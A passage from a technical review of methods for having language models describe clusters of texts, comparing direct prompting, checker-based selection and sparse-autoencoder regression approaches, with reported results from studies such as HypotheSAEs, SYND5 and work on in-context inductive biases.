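Liu, Yu and He gave their describer either a task description alone or a task description with examples. They did not test examples alone, which is the strongest objection to applying their results to clusters. A researcher who clusters a model's representations has examples but no description of the class, because that description is what the researcher is trying to find. The describer therefore gets no label, such as "unhealthy comments", that could prompt a stock answer.

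Describers can follow the data in that situation. Zhong and colleagues did not name the classes in their prompt, and their system correctly identified the film reviews in the SUBJ dataset. This evidence comes from a single dataset, though, and from an older describer that the researchers had trained for the task.

Qiu and colleagues offer broader evidence from artificial tasks that a model was unlikely to have seen in training. In one, MiniSCAN, GPT-4 had to work out the grammar of an invented language from 14 examples in which words such as "dax" stood for colours or for operations on them. It never got a whole set of new questions right when it answered them directly, but it got up to 95% of the sets completely right when it wrote grammar rules, revised them after feedback and left a separate program to apply them. The model's prior cannot have supplied the meaning of "dax". Performance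 still dropped when the researchers replaced the colours with invented words as well, so familiarity mattered.

Cluster prompts also contain hints. For example, Venhoff and colleagues instruct the describer to look for a cognitive function. The texts can be hints too, since a few recipes near the top of a sample may be enough to suggest "is about cooking". Even without a hint, a describer may favor one kind of feature when two fit the examples equally well.

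Researchers could measure this for their own clusters by giving the describer the usual instructions without any texts. If it produces the same description, the description may still be true, but it is weak evidence that the describer learned anything from the cluster. A related control would be to shuffle the texts among clusters before asking for descriptions.

### Writing a rule and using it

Alternatively, the describer may have picked up the right pattern from the examples but written down a different one. This has happened in rule-induction studies, in which a model has to infer a hidden rule from examples.

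*An Incomplete Loop* (Liu, Neubig and Andreas, 2024) describes an experiment that gave models five pairs of numbers produced by a function of the form y = ax + b. The models had to state the function and, separately, predict the output for a new input. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the correlation between getting the function right and getting the prediction right was 0.0013, where 0 means no relation. GPT-4-turbo stated the correct function so consistently that the researchers could not calculate a correlation, yet only about 30% of its direct predictions were right. With the true function in the prompt, that rose to 96%.

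In more complicated tasks, several rules may fit the same five examples, so a wrong rule does not always mean the model reasoned badly. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) avoided this problem in *Beyond Prediction*. Their items had seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and a hidden rule that depended on at most four of them. Four open models read 100 or 200 labelled items, enough to rule out every other rule of the permitted form. Average accuracy for each model and type of rule ranged from 67% to 83% for direct predictions, but only from 50% to 63% for predictions made from the rules the models wrote. Guessing would give 50%.

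No model identified exactly the right set of attributes. On average, the models listed between 6.6 and 7.5 attributes as relevant, which is nearly all of them. They failed to exclude irrelevant attributes, and their mistakes were not mainly stock answers. This counts against the claim that wrong rules generally come from the prior.

A second experiment by Liu, Wan and Liu fits the prior view better. When they told the models which attributes mattered and which levels satisfied the rule, the models usually wrote the correct rule. The researchers then added one wrong level per attribute to this hint. Although the examples contradicted the wrong levels, the share of correct rules fell in 11 of 12 combinations of model and rule type. For rules that required at least one of several conditions, it fell from 81–100% to 0–38%. The models had some reason to trust the hint because it was in their instructions,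 but the same is true of a hint about a cluster's topic.

Training removed most of the problem in this artificial setting. After training on both stating rules and making predictions, a much smaller model got 97% of rules completely correct, up from 0%. Asking models to reason step by step or revise their own answers did not reliably help.

A model can write a correct rule and still fail to apply it. When Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 apply the MiniSCAN rules it had written, instead of using the separate program, the share of sets it got completely right fell from over 80% to almost zero. Deciding whether a text is a recipe should be much easier, because the MiniSCAN rules require several nested steps. But a checker could have similar trouble with a long description that has several conditions, and might reject the description even though it is true.

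Some newer work finds a correlation between stating rules accurately and performing well. In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a set of text games, models that stated the rules better also tended to play more efficiently, with a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people. *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) reports that models that state more accurate rules about images also answer more questions correctly. These results compare whole models or whole tasks, so a more capable model can do better on both measures even if its answer to a particular question does not depend on the rule it wrote.

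A model that has described a cluster may sort new texts correctly by comparing them with the examples in its prompt, so its success at sorting does not show that its description is accurate. Testing the description requires a separate checker that has not seen those examples.

### Reasoning models

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of the comparison by Liu, Yu and He using a current reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4o and the other models they used are now well behind the best available, and a newer model might make more use of 30 examples.

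Related studies of early reasoning models give little reason to assume that extended reasoning helps. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tested eight models on games with obvious "normal" rules and hidden "special" ones. Most scored above 90% on the normal rules. On one special rule in chess, models without extended reasoning scored 55% to 65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%. The study suggests that long chains of reasoning can introduce wrong assumptions that later steps build on.

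OpenAI's reasoning model o3 also sometimes wrote rules that worked by accident. In a visual puzzle from *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), the solution involved a grey template. o3's rule was to delete the most frequent colour, which happened to be grey in every example. This rule fits all the examples, so a test on similar puzzles would not expose the flaw.

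A strong prior can also help. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) used a language model to propose short programs and kept the one with the lowest error on data held back for testing. This often recovered the exact rule from a few examples, because the model's prior directed the search towards sensible programs. According to the study, the method may need more proposals the further the true rule is from that prior. If a describer has a one in ten thousand chance of writing the right rule on each attempt, 60 attempts will almost certainly miss it.

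## The view that statistics should find the difference and the model only name it

A third group of researchers would use a statistical method to compare the texts inside the cluster with those outside and pick out what differs. The model would only put the result into words, so the researchers would not rely on it to propose the right rule.

The main argument for this view is that a statistical method can use every text. Suppose a property occurs in 5% of a cluster's texts and in 1% of the others. A language model that reads ten texts from the cluster has a 60% chance of seeing no example of the property, and a single example would look like chance. A statistical method that compares 5,000 texts from the cluster with 5,000 others would find the property about 250 times inside the cluster and 50 times outside, a gap that would almost never arise by chance.

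The describer's prior also does not affect the selection, because the features have no names yet when the method chooses among them. The search takes little compute, since a small network can compute thousands of features for a text in one pass, while a checker has to reread every text to score each written rule. A researcher can therefore consider thousands of candidates instead of 60, but cannot select a property that the network has not learned.

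### Encode, select, name

The main example is HypotheSAEs, which Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. They designed it to find what predicts an outcome, such as a speaker's political party. To describe a cluster, a researcher would use membership in it as the outcome, with 1 for texts inside the cluster and 0 for texts outside.

In the first step, an embedding model converts each text into a vector e of 1,536 numbers, and a sparse autoencoder rewrites that vector as

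z = ReLU(TopK(W(e − b) + c)).

W, b and c are learned numbers. The network computes a value for each of M features, keeps the k highest, and sets the rest and any negative values to zero. Training adjusts the network until it can rebuild e from z with little error. For speeches in the US Congress, M was 4,096 and k was 32, so each speech had at most 32 active features. A larger M gives finer distinctions. In restaurant reviews, a small network might learn one feature for price, while a larger one learns separate features for high and low prices.

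The second step selects the features that best predict the outcome y. It uses a lasso, a regression that chooses coefficients β to minimise

(1/N) Σ (yᵢ − zᵢ·β)² + λ Σ |βₘ|.

The first term penalises wrong predictions over the N texts. The second penalises every coefficient that is not zero, so most features drop out. Movva and colleagues adjust λ until the number of features they want remains, usually 20. For yes/no outcomes, they use a logistic version. The regression fits all the features together, so it tends to drop a feature that only repeats what another predicts.

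The language model is first used in the third step. GPT-4o reads ten texts in which a feature is strongly active and ten in which it is weakly active (or inactive, in some later versions), then names a concept found only in the first ten. It writes three names per feature. GPT-4o-mini checks each name on 200 texts, and the system keeps the name with the highest F1. The method therefore still checks the wording of the names, but not the choice of feature.

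### How much a name can lose

Movva and colleagues prove that an accurate name keeps most of a feature's predictive power. Let S(feature) be the difference in the average outcome between texts where the feature is active and texts where it is not, and let S(name) be the same difference between texts that fit the name and texts that do not. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1, then

S(name) ≥ S(feature) − (1 − min(precision, recall)) / m.

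Here precision and recall measure how well the name matches the texts in which the feature is active. The divisor m is the share of texts without the feature or the share that do not fit the name, whichever is smaller. It is close to 1 when few texts have the feature and few fit the name.

If a feature with S = 0.6 is active in 10% of texts and its name also fits 10%, precision and recall of 0.9 guarantee that the name's own S is at least 0.49, a loss of at most 0.11. With precision and recall of 0.5, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.04. A good score on the F1 check does not secure the guarantee, because the inequality requires precision and recall over all the texts and the check uses only strongly and weakly active ones.

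### The comparison with direct prompting

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. HypoGeniC is the direct-prompting method that Liu, Yu and He also tested. BERTopic clusters the texts and then has a language model name the clusters. NLParam, from *Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024), learns its features from the outcome.

In two tests with known answers, a text counted as positive if it belonged to any of five topics, and the methods had to recover them. In three real tasks, each method produced 20 descriptions to predict which of two headlines got more clicks, how many stars a restaurant review gave, or which party a speaker belonged to. A description counted as significant if it helped predict the outcome on new texts after allowing for the other 19. AUC is the chance that a prediction ranks a random positive text above a random negative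 one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | F1, Wikipedia topics | F1, bill topics | Significant descriptions (of 60) | AUC, party | Cost, party task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 | 0.67 | 45 | 0.70 | $1.29 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 | 0.65 | 23 | 0.64 | $0.19 |
| NLParam | 0.15 | 0.32 | 24 | 0.65 | $69.92 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 | 0.25 | 20 | 0.68 | $11.02 |

HypotheSAEs found about twice as many separate differences as any other method. It predicted only slightly better overall, with an AUC of 0.70 against 0.68 for direct prompting. On restaurant reviews, HypoGeniC predicted slightly better than HypotheSAEs, though it used rules such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which mostly restate the rating. The advantage of HypotheSAEs is therefore mainly variety, and its higher count of significant descriptions does not show that each one is more faithful.

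The comparison with HypoGeniC was also uneven. HypoGeniC used its default model, GPT-4o-mini, to write its rules, while HypotheSAEs used the stronger GPT-4o, so some of the gap may come from the difference in models.

The same five researchers defend the approach more generally in *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025). They acknowledge a series of negative results about sparse autoencoders but argue that these results concern acting on known concepts. They consider sparse autoencoders more useful for discovering unknown concepts, which is what a researcher with an unlabelled cluster needs to do.

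### Learned directions and simple counts

In their 2024 study, Zhong and colleagues fit features to the task, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its features before anyone specifies what to explain. A written description is either true or false of a text, so a computer cannot improve it by small adjustments. Their system therefore starts with a direction in the space of text vectors, which it can adjust gradually. It sorts texts from the weakest to the strongest match with that direction and asks a language model what kind of text tends to appear towards the end of the list. It keeps the five proposed descriptions that best track the direction and chooses the one that best fits the data. For ten rounds, it then removes the least useful description, fits a new direction in its place and describes that direction in the same way.

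On five clustering datasets with known topics, the average F1 was 0.27 for plain prompting and 0.64 for the full method. A version without directions, which tried randomly chosen proposals in each round and kept whichever fitted the data best, scored 0.56. Supporters of checking can point to this result, since most of the improvement did not require a statistical search and the directions added 0.08.

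A description could again score high even if it was only correlated with the right one. For the topic "athlete", the method produced "sports", which had an F1 of 0.98.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use counts instead of regression. They use a sparse autoencoder trained on the internal representations of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. The autoencoder has more than 61,000 features that are already labeled. To compare two collections of documents, they calculate the share of documents in each collection that activate a given feature, then subtract one share from the other. They describe clusters the same way, by comparing the documents inside a cluster with those outside it.

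In two tests with known differences, a judge model rated how closely the top five features matched the right answer, giving 1 for the same meaning and 0.5 for a related one. The average was 0.75 for differences between film genres and 0.8 for differences between tones of voice. Jiang and colleagues also compared answers from different language models and found, for example, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than nine other models. The differences they reported were larger, on average, than those found by two prompting methods, which cost two to eight times as much.

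Another test shows why counting helps with rare patterns. The researchers added ten texts containing planted combinations of features, such as Croatian full of emojis, to 990 ordinary texts. Counting which features occurred together recovered the combinations. A language model read the whole collection in ten shuffled orders and found the combinations in only some of those runs.

In the comparison of models, statistics produced the shortlist, but the language model still helped to decide which differences the reader saw. Jiang and colleagues had the top 200 features relabelled because some existing labels were bad, then asked a model to condense the list into at most ten of the "most significant, interesting differences".

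### When the best predictor is the wrong one

A feature can predict cluster membership well without being the real difference. In the invented cluster of instructions, most texts are recipes, so a regression could select a cooking feature, just as a describer might write "is about cooking".

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) addresses the problem of confounds, which are factors that go along with the outcome and make unrelated features look important. It cites earlier research in which mentions of national parks predicted a US politician's party. Parks are not a partisan subject, but some states have more public land than others.

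Their method builds on HypotheSAEs and changes only the selection step. The researcher names one or more covariates, which are properties to hold constant, and divides the texts into groups (strata) with the same covariate values. Within each stratum, the method subtracts the average from every feature and from the outcome:

z̃ = z − (average z in the stratum)

ỹ = y − (average y in the stratum)

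This step, called demeaning, removes differences between strata, so the lasso can use only differences within them. The method then weights each text by 1 divided by the number of texts in its stratum, so that large strata don't outweigh small ones.

In the invented example, 80 of the 100 texts inside the cluster and 4 of the 100 outside are about cooking. If the researcher makes cooking the covariate, one stratum has the 84 cooking texts and the other has the remaining 116. A feature that records whether a text is about cooking has the same value throughout each stratum, so after demeaning it is zero everywhere and cannot predict anything. A feature for step-by-step instructions still varies among the 116 texts, where it is active in nearly all of the 20 inside the cluster and few of the 96 outside, so the regression can now find it.

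However, the researcher first had to suspect cooking. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot discover which covariates matter or correct for one that nobody supplied.

Demeaning also requires a difference to point the same way in every stratum. To handle differences that reverse, Xu and colleagues multiply each feature by the covariate and add the products to the regression, so that a feature can have an effect in one stratum even if its overall effect is zero. They tested this with bills whose subjects swapped sides after 2011. Similarity to the right answers was 0.60 with the added products, 0.48 with the plain lasso, and 0.45 with demeaning and reweighting.

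### The experiment with unequal groups

The main test of demeaning and reweighting used summaries of bills from the US Congress. Each collection had 1,200 summaries in set A and 1,200 in set B. The summaries covered six topics, three from government and the economy and three from social policy. Within each topic, the two sets came from different subtopics. For health, A might contain bills about mental health and B bills about the drug industry. Each method could produce three descriptions, and only the three social-policy differences counted as correct.

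A ratio r controlled the share of social policy bills in set A. At r = 0.50, they made up half the set. At r = 0.20, set A contained 80 bills from each social policy subtopic (240 of 1,200 in total) and 320 from each government subtopic. Set B had the opposite mix.

The table gives averages over ten runs. A language model scored how similar each description was to its reference, on the same scale from 0 to 1. F1 measures whether the descriptions matched the right texts.

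| Method | Similarity, r = 0.50 | Similarity, r = 0.35 | Similarity, r = 0.20 | F1, r = 0.50 | F1, r = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Demeaning and reweighting | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Demeaning only | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Plain lasso | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| "Random" | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
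| Direct prompting | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Direct prompting with topic labels | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

For the oracle, the describer received 20 texts from exactly the two subtopics it had to tell apart. At the strongest imbalance, demeaning and reweighting matched the oracle in similarity (0.73 against 0.72) but had a clearly lower F1. The plain lasso reached 0.39, and direct prompting fell below 0.10.

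The "random" baseline, which surprisingly did better than direct prompting, described real texts rather than guessing at the difference between A and B. Xu and colleagues drew 20 texts, split them arbitrarily into two halves and had the describer name a difference between the halves. Half of all the bills were about social policy, so the describer often saw such bills, and a description that merely named a related subject could earn half a point. Direct prompting compared the real sets, where the government subtopics dominated A, and probably used its three descriptions on those subtopics.

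Such descriptions could have been faithful. At r = 0.20, a describer that reported the government subtopics would have named real and much larger differences between A and B, but scored badly because the researchers wanted a minority difference. At r = 0.50, where neither theme dominated, direct prompting with topic labels had about the same F1 as the plain lasso. The collapse at lower ratios therefore doesn't show that describers invent differences.

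The covariates also helped the successful method find the target. They were labels for the three social-policy topics, which divided the bills into four strata, one for each topic and one for everything else. The method weighted the strata equally, so social policy received three quarters of the total weight although it made up half of the texts. The second prompting version included the same labels, but its instructions were to find patterns that were strong either overall or within a stratum, which did not direct it away from the government bills.

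Xu and colleagues also chose the autoencoder's settings by similarity to the right answers on separate data. For direct prompting, they tried several sample sizes and a newer model, GPT-5.4, without consistent gains, but they did not tune the prompting for each condition. The experiment is good evidence that a researcher can steer a regression towards a chosen comparison more reliably than they can steer a prompt.

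On real data the effect was modest. In congressional speeches and maths lessons, seven or eight of the ten descriptions per dataset closely matched those from the plain lasso. Experts rated the five new descriptions at 3.10 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 2.50 for the five that only the plain lasso had found. This result is weak because there were only two experts per dataset and five descriptions on each side.

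### Letting the description define the cluster

Another approach avoids the mismatch between a cluster and its description by writing the description first. *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions* (Wang, Shang and Zhong, 2023) calls the task GoalEx. The user states a goal, such as grouping comments by the fault they find. A language model reads samples and proposes 30 to 50 descriptions of possible clusters, and a second model decides which texts each description fits. An optimisation program then selects a fixed number of descriptions so that about one fits each text. It penalises every text that no selected description fits and, less heavily, each extra match.

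GoalEx puts a text in a cluster because the checker judged the cluster's description true of it, so the description is faithful by construction if the checker is right. In a test on 12 collections, people saw a text with two descriptions, one of its own cluster and one of another, and chose correctly 80% of the time. Their errors suggest that the checker and human readers do not always agree. People chose correctly 71% of the time for clusters of text vectors and 56% for a topic model, but for those two methods they saw only lists of words instead of descriptions.

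Real collections do not divide neatly into describable groups. On average, the selected descriptions covered only 66% of the texts, and 60% of the texts fitted exactly one description. Wang and colleagues suggest that leaving a text out may be better than forcing it into an incoherent group. The method can also miss a whole category. On a set of encyclopedia articles with 14 topics, it merged animals and plants into "biology" and had no separate cluster for animals.

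GoalEx does not explain a language model's own clusters, because it uses the descriptions to decide which texts belong together. If "is about cooking" becomes the rule of membership, the printer manuals leave the cluster and the restaurant reviews may enter. The description fits the new cluster but does not explain why the model represented recipes and printer manuals alike.

### Naming is still describing

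The main objection to the statistical approach is that its last step repeats the original problem and can fail in the same ways. A language model still reads positive and negative examples and writes a rule, although the positives now share an active feature instead of a cluster.

Experiments by Movva and colleagues show how much the choice of name matters. They had GPT-4o name each of 20 features from restaurant reviews ten times, with different samples. The median F1 was 0.79 for the best name and 0.53 for the worst. One feature's best name was about disputes over "billing or refunds", and its worst was about the restaurant's attempts to respond to a problem. Only the first helped to predict the rating. Names could also be too narrow when the describer was given only the most strongly active texts.

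The loss from naming features varied between datasets. When Movva and colleagues replaced the 20 selected features with their names, the explained share of variation in restaurant ratings fell by 0.06. The same step caused no loss for congressional speeches. For headlines, the largest loss came earlier, when the autoencoder replaced the original vectors, so better names could not have recovered it.

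The oracle result in the bill experiment supports the same conclusion. The oracle had ideal examples and no search to do, yet its similarity to the references was still only about 0.7. Some of that shortfall may come from the references, which were fixed topic labels, or from the judge.

The naming prompt can also reintroduce expectations. For the maths lessons, Xu and colleagues gave the describer sample answers, including one about a teacher who follows up on confusion "with probing questions". Half of the descriptions from their new method were about teachers asking students to explain their work. These descriptions may well be true, since checkers found such behaviour more often in the better-rated lessons. But the lasso tends to drop features that repeat one another, so five features with nearly the same name may differ in ways their names do not capture.

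Supporters can reply that a feature is easier to name than a cluster. If it stands for a single concept, the describer has less to interpret, and a checker can compare the name with the feature's recorded activity. If the name is poor, a researcher can ask for another without changing which feature the regression selected. But a list of well-named features may still not describe the cluster. If the autoencoder has features for recipes, tyres and printers but none for instructions, the regression can predict membership from those three subjects. The names can then all be accurate but leave out what the cluster's members have in common, which is that they are instructions.

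## Does the description name the real difference or the most noticeable one?

A description that names a noticeable feature of a cluster is faithful if the feature separates the cluster from the texts outside it as well as the property the researcher had in mind does. It is unfaithful if the feature is equally common inside and outside the cluster, or is more common inside only because it is correlated with the property that actually separates the two groups.

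In the invented cluster of instructions, "is about cooking" can fall into any of these cases:

| Texts inside | Texts outside | About cooking, inside (of 100) | About cooking, outside (of 100) | Validity of "is about cooking" | Validity of "gives step-by-step instructions" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 recipes, 20 other instructions | 80 food essays, 20 other texts | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 80 recipes, 20 other instructions | Random texts | 80 | 4 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
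| 100 recipes | Random texts | 100 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

When the texts outside the cluster are food essays, the cooking rule names something that both groups share. With random texts outside, as in the original example, the rule is only correlated with what actually separates the groups. In that case, if the cluster contains only recipes, the cooking rule and the true rule fit about equally well. A researcher could try to tell them apart by running a printer manual through the model and checking whether it lands in the cluster.

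Correlated features are hard to recognise in real data. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared happy moments reported by women and by men. Their system found that the women's accounts more often mention children or family, with a validity of 0.08. They point out that women may simply mention other people more often, in which case family would be only one part of a broader difference.

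A careless checker makes such cases even harder. Zhong and colleagues warned their human checkers not to assume that a review praising a flight also praises the breakfast. If a checker makes this mistake, a correlated rule can score almost as high as the true one.

### A distractor that separates better

The same study introduced SYND5, a set of 300 artificial problems with known answers. GPT-4 and Claude wrote 54,000 texts following instructions such as "Write a rap about a sports team recruiting athletes in French", so the researchers knew the topic, style and language of every text.

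Each problem has two sets of ten texts that differ in two ways. One difference, the distractor, separates the sets completely. For example, all the texts in set A are in English and all those in set B are in French. The other difference, such as topic, is the one the user wants to know about. A share V of set A is about sports and the same share of set B is about art, where V is 0.6, 0.8 or 1. In this example, the correct answer is "is sports-related", and "is in English" counts as wrong.

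Like the 2022 system, this one uses 60 proposals and a checker, but its prompt can also state the user's goal. Without a goal, the prompt asked only how the two sets differ. Versions with a checker returned the proposal with the highest estimated validity, and versions without a checker returned a random one. A Claude model then judged whether the answer meant the same as the reference.

| Describer | Goal and checker | Checker only | Goal only | Neither |
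|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| text-davinci-003 (a version of GPT-3) | 12% | 2% | 4% | 1% |

These low scores are not evidence that the descriptions were unfaithful. The distractor, "is in English", is true of every text in set A and false of every text in set B, so its validity is 1. The validity of "is sports-related" cannot exceed V, so the distractor separates the sets better when V is 0.6 or 0.8, and at least as well when V is 1. A describer that answers "is in English" describes the data correctly, although the answer is useless to someone who asked about topic.

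Without the goal, even a perfect describer would do badly, because it would name the distractor whenever V was below 1 and could only guess between the two differences when they tied. If the three values of V were equally common, it would score about 17% (⅓ × ½). GPT-4 with the checker scored 15%, but it probably wasn't behaving like a perfect describer, because its score rose to 43% when Zhong and colleagues also accepted answers that were merely similar to the reference. Either GPT-4 often described the intended dimension loosely when the distractor separated the groups better, or the judging was lenient.

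With both the goal and the checker, GPT-4 scored 53% on the looser standard. About a quarter of its answers were therefore near misses, and at most 47% could have named the distractor alone, though the exact share can't be determined from the published scores.

The goal and the checker probably help at different stages. A checker that ranks proposals by validity will rank the distractor first if it is among them, so the goal has to keep it from being proposed. On 100 real problems, including the goal in the prompt raised the share of text-davinci-003's proposals that the researchers rated directly relevant from 52% to 79%. The checker can then discard proposals that fit neither difference. On New York Times articles sorted by topic and location, GPT-4 scored 55% with the goal and the checker and 16% with neither.

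A researcher with an unlabelled cluster usually isn't looking for a particular kind of difference, so if language perfectly separates the cluster from the rest of the data, language is the correct description. A researcher who already knows about the language difference and wants to find others can state a goal, or hold language constant with the covariate method of Xu and colleagues.

### Two features that fit equally well

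In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested which feature a model relies on when two features explain the labelled examples equally well. They gave sets of 16 such examples to versions of GPT-3. In one set, the reviews labelled 1 were positive and ended with an exclamation mark, while those labelled 0 were negative and ended with a full stop. The models then labelled 1,200 new reviews in which the two features implied different labels, such as negative reviews ending with an exclamation mark.

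The version trained to follow instructions, text-davinci-002, labelled 99.1% of the new reviews by sentiment and 0.9% by punctuation. It favoured sentiment almost as strongly when the alternative was the length of the review, words in capitals or the presence of particular words. The most noticeable feature can therefore be the meaning of the text when the real difference is a surface detail, the reverse of the more familiar worry that models rely on superficial cues.

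Which feature a model favors depends on the model and the task. Neither the original GPT-3 nor text-davinci-002 clearly favored toxicity over the other features of online comments. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the original GPT-3 followed competing features, such as shared words, in 68% of cases, while text-davinci-002 followed the logical relation in 66%. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the texts alone which feature a model is most likely to describe.

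Si and colleagues then tried four ways to shift the preference away from sentiment. They replaced half the examples with ones whose labels followed the other feature and contradicted sentiment. They used meaningful labels, such as "short" and "long", instead of 1 and 0. They instructed the model to use the other feature. They added an explanation to every example, such as "the review ends with an exclamation mark, so the answer is 1". The table gives the percentage of new reviews that text-davinci-002 labelled by the feature competing with sentiment.

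| Competing feature | No change | Half the examples replaced | Meaningful labels | Instruction | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final punctuation | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.4 | about 15 | 49.5 |
| Length | 1.4 | 23.9 | 72.3 | 18.9 | 57.4 |
| Words in capitals | 1.6 | 43.8 | 12.8 | 38.3 | 44.0 |
| Source (film or business reviews) | 7.6 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 73.6 |

All four methods worked well for the source of the review, which is mostly a matter of topic. None of them made the model follow punctuation more than half the time, even though the explanations stated the punctuation rule 16 times. So telling a model to look at form may not be enough to correct its tendency to describe meaning.

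The experiment measured labels, not written descriptions. A model that sorts by sentiment might still mention punctuation if asked to list every difference. The models are also several generations old.

### A noticeable feature that does not separate

A cleaner test than SYND5 would use a noticeable feature that doesn't separate the cluster from the other texts. Suppose every text inside a cluster ends with an exclamation mark and no text outside does, while half the texts in each group are positive. "Ends with an exclamation mark" then has a validity of 1, and "is positive" has a validity of 0. A describer that answers "is positive" is wrong, and nobody can defend its answer as an equally good or better description.

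The test needs two controls. The researcher should first measure which feature the describer prefers when both fit equally well, as Si and colleagues did. Otherwise "noticeable" only means "the feature the describer named". The researcher should also reverse the test, with sentiment separating the groups and punctuation balanced. If the describer makes mistakes only when punctuation is the separator, the cause is a preference and not a general difficulty with the task.

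One condition in the study by Si and colleagues comes close to this test. After they replaced half the examples, punctuation explained all 16 labels but sentiment explained only eight. If the two labels were still equally common, sentiment had a validity of 0 in the prompt. Text-davinci-002 still labelled 98% of the new reviews by sentiment. This is strong evidence that a model can keep using a noticeable feature after the examples have ruled it out, though the evidence again covers only predictions.

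Newer models seem able to learn from more informative examples. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) gave two of Alibaba's Qwen models either ambiguous examples or examples that identified the task. The models predicted more accurately with the identifying examples, and the advantage generally grew as the number of examples rose from two to eight.

In *HypoBench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a test similar to the balanced one for written rules. They chose a rule, such as admitting students with an A in maths, and generated texts about cases that followed it. They then added up to ten distractor features that had no effect on the outcome. In the admissions example, these were extracurricular activities and "legacy" status, which many people would expect to matter. The describer used HypoGeniC, the method that looks for new hypotheses when the current ones fail.

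The score multiplies the share of true features the model finds by a rating of how accurately it describes their effect. For a version of Llama trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the score fell from 93.8% in the simplest setting to 38.3% with distractors. For GPT-4o-mini, it fell from 75.0% to 41.7%. The score has no penalty for naming extra features, so the drop means the models missed the true feature or described its effect wrongly. Randomly changing some of the labels lowered the scores by about as much, to 40.0% and 36.2% respectively.

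This shows that irrelevant features can keep the model from finding the real difference, but not that the noticeable ones are responsible. Adding ten irrelevant features also gives the model more possibilities to search through, and the researchers did not vary how much each one stood out. These features play no part in the rule, so they should be about equally common in both groups, although chance differences could make some of them look useful in a small sample.

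A describer that is given no texts from outside the cluster could pass a balanced test only by luck. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for example, gives its describer only the ten texts that activate a feature most strongly.

### When form is the real difference

Some clusters depend on form. The footballers' names in BERT shared four properties, one of which was that each name came first in its sentence. A describer biased toward meaning would probably mention only football.

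*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) tested whether models can describe rules about the form of a text. The texts were strings of five words or digits, and the rules included "starts with the word 'lizard'" and "contains a digit". Each model saw 64 labelled examples, half of them altered to exclude similar rules. For the three rules each model applied best, GPT-4 wrote a correct description 72% of the time, compared with 7% for GPT-3.

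The researchers also trained GPT-3 to apply ten of the rules with more than 90% accuracy, but it described none of them correctly in 200 attempts. When it had to choose between two descriptions, such as "contains the word 'lizard'" and "starts with the word 'lizard'", it scored above 50% on only six of the ten rules. The noticeable word was part of the right answer, but the model often could not identify the condition on that word, such as whether the text had to start with it.

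GPT-4's result shows that a model can describe a rule about form when the text has few other noticeable features. Five unrelated words have no topic or tone. In ordinary prose, the describer would also have to overcome the kind of preference that Si and colleagues measured. Older models had trouble even recognising form. *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (2024) set tasks that depended on capitals, final punctuation or rhyme, and many models scored close to chance on some of them.

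Current describers probably do better. *FADE* (2025) found that stronger models and more samples improved descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, although it did not examine features of form separately. Tests with planted answers have also become harder. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) hides 351 known mechanisms in generated data, including cases where the overall trend is the opposite of the trend within each subgroup. But the data come as ready-made variables, so a system doesn't have to identify a feature such as punctuation in a text.

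### What each view predicts

Supporters of checking would say that a describer names a noticeable but wrong feature because it has made too few guesses. In a balanced test, the wrong rule has a validity of 0, and any competent checker should reject it. The correct rule only has to appear once among the proposals. On SYND5, the checker raised GPT-4's accuracy from 8% to 27% when the prompt included the goal, which gives this view some support.

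If a description comes from the model's prior expectations, more guesses would mostly produce the same idea in different words. A model with a prior expectation that reviews differ in sentiment would propose sentiment whatever the examples show. *HypoBench* provides evidence that prior expectations matter. Before seeing any data, the models found more than half of the true rules in the simplest college admissions tasks but fewer than 20% in tasks about elections and personality. After Liu and colleagues reversed the admissions rules, so that students with an F in maths got in, one of the four models found none of the true rules when there were many distractors.

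Supporters of statistical selection would say that the describer is a poor search tool. In a balanced test, a regression would give sentiment no weight and would select punctuation if the features recorded it. But an embedding model trained to capture meaning may not record final punctuation. Selection would not help with SYND5 either. Zhong and colleagues point out that when the goal is to find a difference in topic between English and German texts, a simple word-counting classifier picks out "the" and "die" because those words separate the texts best.

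A balanced test could distinguish between these explanations if researchers kept every proposal as well as the winner:

- If the correct rule is among the proposals and the checker ranks it first, checking is enough.
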